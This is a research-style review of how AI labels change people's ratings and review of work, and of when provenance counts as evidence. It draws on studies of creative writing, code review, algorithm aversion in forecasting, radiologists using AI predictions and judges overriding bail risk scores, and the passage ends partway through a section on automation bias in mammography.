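# Discounting work because AI helped produce it, and the effect on the quality of human review

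## What discounting for AI use means and how review quality is measured

Discounting for AI use means rating a piece of work lower, or trusting its author less, because AI helped produce it. Researchers have found the effect in judgments of fiction, poetry, visual art and computer code, often when the work was identical except for its label. It matters when someone must decide whether work is good enough to use, such as an editor choosing a manuscript or a programmer approving a colleague's change. Suspicion might make that person look harder and catch more mistakes, but it might equally make them reject good work without catching any more mistakes.

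Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people in the United States the same short story, which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. All participants first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story. They rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of literary quality than the other half, who were told nothing more and so assumed Brown had written it. The gaps were widest for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere.

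The label hardly changed behaviour. The two groups spent about the same time reading, and the sums they offered to read the ending differed by 0.2 cents. Even the 37% who said they valued human writing more offered about the same under either label, although their ratings were half a standard deviation lower with the AI label. The share who remembered which character had said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower in the AI group, which hints that the label changed how people read. Because the comparison was between ChatGPT and an acclaimed author, some of the rating gap may be due to Brown's reputation.

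*Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, uses the term "pure attribution design" for experiments that hold the content fixed and vary only the claimed source. *Provenance* is how a piece of work came about, including whether and how much its maker used AI. An *AI label* is any statement shown to an evaluator that AI helped make the work, whether true or assigned by an experimenter. An *AI-use disclosure* is an AI label supplied by the person submitting the work. *AI-assisted* work is done by a person with AI help, while *AI-generated* work is made mostly or entirely by AI. The *disclosure penalty* is the drop in rating, trust or reward that an AI label alone causes.

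*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who judged creative writing less favourably when told that AI had generated it or helped to write it. The penalty was small, averaging 6.2% according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Neither humanising the AI nor presenting the work as a collaboration reliably reduced it.

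### The work, its author and an algorithm's advice

An evaluator who marks something down for AI use may be discounting any of four separate things: the work, its author's ability, the author's honesty or effort, or an algorithm's advice.

Abel and Johnson's readers scored the work itself. A university reading an application essay mostly wants to learn about the applicant, and a good essay is weaker evidence of a student's writing ability if a chatbot drafted half of it. The university can lower its estimate of the student and still give the essay full marks. Judgments of honesty are separate from both. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use lost trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though their work might have been excellent. A reader who thinks a text took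 only seconds of effort may also enjoy it less without believing it contains any errors.

Advice is different because the evaluator still has to decide whether to use it, as when a forecaster takes or ignores an algorithm's prediction. *Algorithm aversion* is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. People show it in forecasting experiments after seeing an algorithm err. *Automation bias* is the opposite error, accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. The same person can be prone to both, on different days or for different tasks.

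These judgments are hard to separate in practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Asked what shaped their initial trust in a human-written change, 77.9% chose the author's track record. A change written by an AI agent has no such record behind it, or not in the same form. 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes, and at least some of that gap could come from the missing track record rather than from evidence that the code is worse.

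### When provenance is evidence

Logic textbooks warn against judging a claim by where it came from, a mistake they call the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a reference-book chapter, defines it as advocating for a conclusion "based solely on origin". *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the APA that disputes the label, includes a standard example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used that history to argue against bans elsewhere, though it has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

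But a belief's origin is often informative, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains when. If a process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, learning that a belief came from that process is a good reason to think it true. Inferring that a belief is false is harder, because the process would have to be "anti-reliable", wrong much more often than right. Klement gives the example of the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives haphazard answers to yes-or-no questions. It is right about half the time, so learning that someone consulted one shows that their belief lacks support, but not that it is false.

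Few sources of professional work are anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right. If a fifth of the code from an AI tool has a defect, knowing that the tool wrote a piece of code isn't enough to conclude that the code is probably broken. But a reviewer usually needs to decide whether the risk is low enough to accept the work, not whether the work is probably broken, and a process that is right most of the time can still leave too much risk.

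Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. In odds form it reads:

odds of soundness after a check = odds of soundness before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the work is sound, divided by its probability if the work is defective. The odds before the check come from the *base rate*, the share of work of that kind that is defective.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of human work and 20% of AI-assisted work is defective. The odds that an item is sound are then 9:1 and 4:1, and a reviewer who knows nothing else is right to consider the label, because AI assistance doubles the risk of a defect. Suppose both items then pass a test that every sound item passes but only 2% of defective items pass. The likelihood ratio is 100/2, or 50, so the odds become 450:1 and 200:1, and the defect risks fall to about 0.2% and 0.5%. The test reduces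 the difference in risk between the two items from ten percentage points to about 0.3.

A weak test lowers the risks much less. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the remaining risks are about 5% and 11%, so the label still matters a good deal.

In the limit, inspection makes the label irrelevant. This is *screening off*: inspection of the content has told the reviewer everything that provenance could have told them about quality, so that

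P(sound | content, provenance) = P(sound | content)

The same idea explains why argument can screen off authority. A listener who hears only an assertion about rocks should care whether a geologist made it. Once the listener understands the full argument and has checked its references, the speaker's profession adds little, because it was useful as a sign that good arguments probably existed and the listener can now judge the arguments directly.

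The passed test in the example does not quite screen off the label, because the odds still differ by the same factor of 2.25. The absolute risk is smaller, and that is what matters for most purposes, although an organisation that accepts a hundred thousand changes a year might care about the difference between 0.2% and 0.5%. To screen off the label fully, an inspection must cover everything relevant and the reviewer must be competent to follow it. Experts still deserve slightly more trust after they have given their argument, because they are more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned.

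Provenance can also change how informative a check is. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a theory built from programmers' online discussions, describes AI code as often having "surface plausibility", meaning that it looks clean and idiomatic whether or not it works. If defective AI work passes the test 10% of the time instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 10 and the risk after a pass is 2.4%, not 0.5%. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to reason this way. For human-written changes, 41.0% said that tests covering the risky behaviour most often persuaded them to approve, compared with 23.8% for AI-written ones. Some also complained that AI-generated tests were superficial.

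So a discount can be sound reasoning if the numbers behind it are right, but reviewers rarely know the defect rate for the kind of work they are reviewing. A rate measured on last year's tool may be badly out of date, because a track record describes the model version it was collected under (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice, by marking an argument down for being clumsy and then again because AI wrote it.

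People who discount work because of AI use may not be estimating defect rates at all. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A person applying a base rate would discount an AI-written profile regardless of which other profiles they saw.

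### Sensitivity and threshold

*Review quality* is how well a reviewer separates sound work from defective work. It is measured by two kinds of error. A *missed defect* is defective work that the reviewer accepts, and a *false rejection* is sound work that the reviewer rejects or marks down as defective.

Counting total errors isn't enough to measure review quality, because the total combines the effects of two properties of the reviewer. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments made on noisy evidence, separates them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, observed accuracy depends on both how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and how cautiously they set their criterion for responding. For a reviewer, *sensitivity* is the ability to tell sound work from defective work, whatever their strictness. The *threshold* is how much apparent quality they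 demand before accepting work. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 AI-assisted items, 20 of them defective. She catches 70% of the defective items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Then she learns that AI helped produce the items. She may become stricter without getting better at spotting defects, or she may inspect more closely.

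| | Defects caught | Sound items flagged | Missed defects | False rejections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 70% | 10% | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| Stricter threshold, same sensitivity | 90% | 30% | 2 | 24 | 74 |
| Closer inspection | 90% | 10% | 2 | 8 | 90 |

Missed defects fall from six to two in both of the last two rows, so counting only missed defects would make the two reviewers look equally improved. However, the stricter reviewer also made 16 more false rejections, and the closer reader spent more time, which the table doesn't show.

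The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is z(share of defects caught) minus z(share of sound items flagged), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Her d′ is 1.81 under both ordinary and stricter review, so strictness by itself did not help her tell defective items from sound ones. Closer inspection raises it to 2.56.

A higher threshold can still be the right choice. Moving from ordinary to stricter review here prevents four missed defects but adds 16 false rejections, so it is justified if a missed defect does more than four times as much harm as a false rejection. In software that doses patients, it surely does. If only 10 of the 100 items were defective, the same move would prevent two missed defects and add 18 false rejections, so a missed defect would have to do more than nine times as much harm. A stricter threshold is therefore easier to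 justify where defects are more common, but this reasoning doesn't support strictness based on dislike or a guess about the base rate.

### How a discount could change a review

A label can affect review by changing only the reviewer's threshold for approval. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time. For human-written changes, 19.4% would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey of code reviewers, asked about revisions that had already passed the same automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation and 21 were more willing. The AI question always came second and mentioned additional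 human explanation, so the paper presents its differences as upper bounds. Both surveys record what people say they do, and neither shows whether the extra caution applies to defective changes or to sound ones.

Reviewers' attention might shift as well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that scepticism towards AI code makes reviewers dig deeper, which makes review more effective but less efficient. That would be a gain in sensitivity, but the proposal is a theory drawn from what practitioners write. Reading more deeply in one place can also mean reading less deeply in another. Rahman and colleagues' respondents reported about as many methods of checking difficult logic for AI-written changes as for human ones (2.90 against 3.03 on average). But for AI-written changes, running the code ranked higher among the ways they spend review time, while understanding the purpose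 of the change and weighing its design ranked lower. A reviewer who works this way should find more crashes, but could well approve more changes that run correctly but have a misguided purpose or a poor design.

Reviewers can also focus on the wrong items. Jarmak points out that when reviewers have to guess which code a machine wrote, they scrutinise the obvious cases more closely and treat the plausible ones as ordinary work. Labels remove the need to guess, but people may then check unlabelled work less carefully. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment on news claims with pictures, in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with those images. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more receptive to false claims with human-made images.

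Some reviewers refuse to read any work that AI helped produce. In the example above, refusing everything would let through none of the 20 defects and reject all 80 sound items. This is the strictest possible threshold, and it involves no discrimination between defective and sound work. Refusal can still make sense where submissions take a lot of time to read and little effort to produce, as maintainers of some software projects have argued about bug reports. It saves reviewers time but doesn't make them better at finding errors.

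Authors respond too, by hiding what they did. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models the choice mathematically. Viewers value content labelled as AI-generated at a fraction *f* of its quality, and if a creator conceals AI use and the platform detects it, viewers apply a further penalty factor *k*. In a stripped-down version, let *q* be the chance of detection. Disclosing yields *f*, and concealing yields 1 with probability 1 − *q* and *kf* with probability *q*. Concealment then pays whenever

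q < (1 − f) / (1 − kf)

With the invented values *f* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.5, hiding AI use has the better expected outcome as long as the chance of detection is below 46%. If viewers discount more heavily, so that *f* is 0.5, that threshold rises to 67%. A harsher discount therefore gives people more reason to hide AI use. It also makes the label less informative to reviewers, because much AI work goes unlabelled and the labelled work comes from people candid enough to disclose it.

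### What the experiments usually measure

Most experiments on AI labels cannot distinguish these effects on review. They record ratings, trust or willingness to accept for items whose real quality is unknown or doesn't vary. Abel and Johnson, for example, used one story, so a lower score would show that the label changed readers' opinions, but not whether it made them better or worse at telling good stories from bad. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that these designs usually hold the true source constant, so they estimate the effect of the label and not of who really made the work. They were not designed to test whether AI work is as good as human work, so their results don't show that it is.

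To measure review quality, an experimenter needs both sound and defective items, must know which are which, and must assign AI-use labels independently of quality. Jarmak recommends that organisations do something similar by comparing equivalent items with and without disclosure and checking whether reviewers detect "seeded defects", errors planted for the purpose. Jarmak suggests that if disclosure leads reviewers to do more but not to fix more, the label may be producing a ritual.

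Rahman and colleagues tabulate eight earlier studies of trust and review around AI-generated code, and only one lists the acceptance of both correct and incorrect changes as its outcome. In that experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) had 385 participants review code with a proposed revision labelled as human or AI work, and counted incorrect revisions accepted and correct ones rejected. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. A small effect is still possible, but the result fits poorly with the large differences that reviewers report in surveys.

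## Forecasting algorithms abandoned after a visible error

Forecasts are easier to score than stories or code because the outcome eventually shows how wrong each one was, so researchers can tell whether people do worse by refusing a machine's help. Decades of comparisons, starting with Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies, had found statistical formulas more accurate on average than human forecasters, yet professionals and laypeople often still preferred human judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested one possible reason, that people give up on an algorithm once they see it make mistakes.

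### Choosing between a person and a model

In three of the five studies, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read data on real past students, including test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and later career success. In the other two studies, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and number of major airports. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

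In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first group made practice forecasts and saw the right answers, and the second saw the model's forecasts and the right answers. The third did both, and a control group had no practice round. In the remaining study, everyone did both.

Participants then chose whether the algorithm's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were the participant's own, except in the last study, where they were a stranger's. In the first admissions study, the bonus was based on forecasts for ten students, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline studies, it was based on a forecast for one state, with $1 for an exact answer, less 15 cents for each rank of error.

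The model outperformed the participants in every condition of every study. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The published test statistics and group sizes imply that in the first study, people who had watched both forecasters were roughly 40 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The gap was roughly 13 and 15 points in the two airline studies, and 24 points when the human forecaster was a stranger.

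Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model make smaller errors. These participants were also less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

Participants' confidence ratings suggest why they abandoned the model after seeing it err. In all four studies that compared groups, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it, but the human's errors, though larger, lowered confidence in the human in only one. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most bet on the human.

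Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people with no practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, and people got about two. The bonus depended only on which forecaster did better, so disappointment with both was no reason to switch to the less accurate one.

Participants also rated people as better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief could justify forgiving a human error if more feedback were coming. But in the first study, nobody received feedback during the ten paid forecasts, and the airline studies had only one paid forecast, so the human had no chance to improve.

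### When people lean on the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure was *weight on advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

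Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163:

- Final estimate of 152: (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 45%
- Final estimate of 149: (149 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 30%

The final estimates here are invented, but the two percentages are the averages from Logg and colleagues' first experiment. People moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the correct answer. Two more experiments used the same method with other tasks.

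| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Same advice labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national-security professionals on the weight task and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by mid-2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, which hurt their accuracy. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate after human advice, but the public's were more accurate after algorithmic advice. The professionals'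 behavior looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a particular dislike of algorithms, though the two samples differed in many ways besides expertise.

People who prefer algorithmic advice can still use too little of it. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates. For the best accuracy, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's 100%. They gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they fell much further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm.

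### What reconciles the two results

One difference is whether people have seen the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on its accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that most people in the earlier experiments also chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, so the two sets of results are compatible. More recently, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two studies with 1,199 people for *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* and found significant algorithm aversion in how people judged mistakes. They also examined whether the bias depends on which method people consider conventional.

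Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose forecast it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without feedback and found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment. Consistent with this, Dietvorst and colleagues found that when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus, people grew more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model hardly changed.

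The kind of task also matters, but the evidence is less consistent. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), citing a 2019 study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, write that consumers generally hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. People in that study trusted algorithms less than human experts in 77% of tasks, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026). Yet Logg and colleagues' participants leaned towards the algorithm when predicting romantic attraction, a very subjective forecasting task. The results may conflict partly because Castelo's participants compared algorithms with experts, while Logg's compared them with ordinary people.

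People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Bo and colleagues tested both in eight language models, all of which rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when shown each forecaster's record and asked to bet, the models chose the algorithm more often, even though the human had the better record in half the trials. Language models are a poor guide to human psychology, but this reversal is a reason not to treat trust ratings as predictions of behaviour.

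Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find that people's preference for AI or humans depends on the circumstances. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) puts consumers' average aversion to AI at 0.21 standard deviations and argues that it is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) draws on 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing and concludes that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

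These averages don't show how often people make a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish refusing algorithms that generally perform better from a "softer" form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence of which is more accurate. Someone who prefers a human because they believe the AI is less capable may be wrong about the AI, but their choice follows from their belief. The 2015 experiments are stronger evidence of a mistake because participants gave up money by choosing a forecaster that most of them had just seen perform worse than the algorithm.

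*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts how often members of the public and a sample from West Point, the US military academy, failed to follow correct algorithmic advice. In rounds where respondents could confirm the right answer by eye, the public did not follow the advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. The study classes every such failure as algorithm aversion, so the figures also include people who were careless or mistaken.

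Attitudes may have shifted since the early experiments. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of responses calling AI "not acceptable at all" in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%. But the survey measured opinions about policy, and people who disapprove of AI making decisions may still take its advice on a forecast.

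### Letting people change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In the first study of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They knew that the model they could use missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who chose the adjustable model moved its forecasts by less than five percentiles on average.

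A later study varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount. The groups that could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of their members used the model.

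More control did not always improve accuracy. In an airline version of the task, letting people change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount raised use of the model from 47% to 77%. But their forecasts were about as inaccurate as those of people who could change nothing, partly because some people made large changes.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task and asked whether explaining the model would work as well as letting people adjust its forecasts. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time of day. Half of them saw charts showing how each factor affected the model's predictions. Letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, close to the original result. The charts made little difference,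 as 63.9% chose the model with them and 60.2% without them.

People who saw the charts made slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team calculated that reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,300 participants. The charts described the model in general, and people saw them before they knew they would have to choose. Explaining each forecast might help more. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, reports a modest overall effect of 0.23 across remedies of all kinds.

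Some adjustments in the bicycle study may have been real corrections. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. This is not strong evidence of skill, because small changes to a good forecast will sometimes improve it by luck.

### From advice to finished work

The unequal treatment of errors could well carry over to judgments of AI-assisted work. An editor who finds an invented citation in an AI-assisted report might distrust the next ten such reports, but attribute a colleague's invented citation to a bad week. Some of this difference can be justified, because many authors use the same tool and one error may be evidence about all their work, whereas a colleague's error is mostly evidence about that colleague. But the editor still needs to compare the tool's defect rate with that of the work that would replace it. Dietvorst's participants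 had the equivalent comparison available, and many still chose the worse forecaster.

Reviewers may also accept AI-assisted work more readily when they can edit it, as forecasters did when they could adjust the model. Accepting the model improved the forecasts because it was more accurate than the people using it. But if the work is defective, a reviewer could make a few small edits, feel comfortable accepting it, and leave the defect in place. Reviewers would then accept more work without getting better at detecting defects, so more defects would get through.

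A reviewer can inspect finished work, which is the biggest difference from Dietvorst's experiments. His participants had to choose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts they were betting on, and they had no right answers to check them against. Their best evidence was the forecasters' past records, so they were right to judge by source, but they chose the worse one. An editor with a complete report can check its figures and references, and thorough checks can make its origin mostly irrelevant to judging its quality. Radiologists and judges who override AI recommendations are in an intermediate position, because they receive advice but can also examine the scan or case file.

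The forecasting experiments also used models that the researchers knew to be more accurate than the participants, which nobody can assume about AI-assisted work in general. Unlike a statistical model, a person who uses AI has a reputation or a salary to lose.

A forecaster can move an estimate partway toward an algorithm's advice, but a reviewer usually has to accept the work, reject it or ask for changes. A small loss of trust that would shift a forecast by a few points can therefore turn an acceptance into a rejection.

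## Radiologists and judges who override AI recommendations

Radiologists and judges who receive an AI recommendation are in effect reviewing the AI's work. They can miss a defect by following a wrong recommendation, or make a false rejection by overriding a right one. Researchers have checked radiologists' decisions against expert diagnoses and judges' decisions against later arrests, and have found many errors of both kinds.

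### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gives the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experimenters varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not use. For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

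One group of 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's reading of the same patient. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured everyone's accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

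The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own assessment would have had an AUC of 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their errors by 4%.

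The AI's help made no difference on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the help when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. More evidence should not make someone who weighs it correctly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment badly.

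### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. The team's model of their reasoning can be written in odds form:

odds of the condition = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (odds from own reading)^d

For a radiologist who reasons correctly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the likelihood ratio did not account for this.

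Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI puts it at 25%. Both estimates mostly reflect the same shadow, so the best combined estimate is somewhere between them, say 27%. But a radiologist who treats the AI as a separate witness will notice that 25% is well above the usual 10% and count it as further evidence of disease:

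- AI's likelihood ratio, ignoring the overlap: (25/75) ÷ (10/90) = 3
- Odds after counting the shadow twice: 3 × (30/70) = 1.29, or a probability of 56%
- Odds with the estimated weights: 3^0.26 × (30/70)^0.88 = 0.63, or a probability of 39%

Underweighting the AI reduces the overshoot, but the estimate still goes up when it should have gone slightly down, which can change the patient's care. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability exceeds about 33%. This radiologist would have stayed at 30% without the AI and correctly recommended no follow-up, but with it she orders an unnecessary one.

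The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, when correct reasoning would have lowered it. The team calculates that ignoring the overlap would push the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, AI assistance did increase the radiologists' error.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction, with few going to a radiologist who sees it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would be worthwhile in many more cases.

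### Judges who override a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the bail decisions of 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. When deciding whether to release defendants before trial, the judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A simple points system used the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges to produce risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

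A judge might agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest but override it only because she wants to release fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In the terms used for reviewers, this comparison holds the threshold fixed and measures sensitivity.

The team also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. By comparing judges, the team estimated how much misconduct would follow if everyone below that score were released. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for that group was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and saw a rate of 16% would be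 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. These are shares of judges whose overrides did harm on balance, not shares of overrides that were wrong. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone, so they were often detaining the wrong people.

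The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers compared a group likely to contain the better judges with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts behind the algorithm's score in much the same way. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better one.

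The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people with violent charges or other warning signs that did predict misconduct. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

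The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Misconduct among the people the weaker judges released did not detectably fall, so they had become stricter without getting better at judging whom to release.

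Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that gave managers a test score of green, yellow or red for each job applicant but let them hire whomever they liked. Managers whose rate of exceptions to the test was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time in the job. The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. But the pattern remained when they looked only at applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where managers were less likely to run out of greens.

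### Clinicians who follow wrong suggestions

In other experiments, clinicians accepted AI suggestions they should have rejected. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions about breast X-rays. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the experimenters told 27 radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

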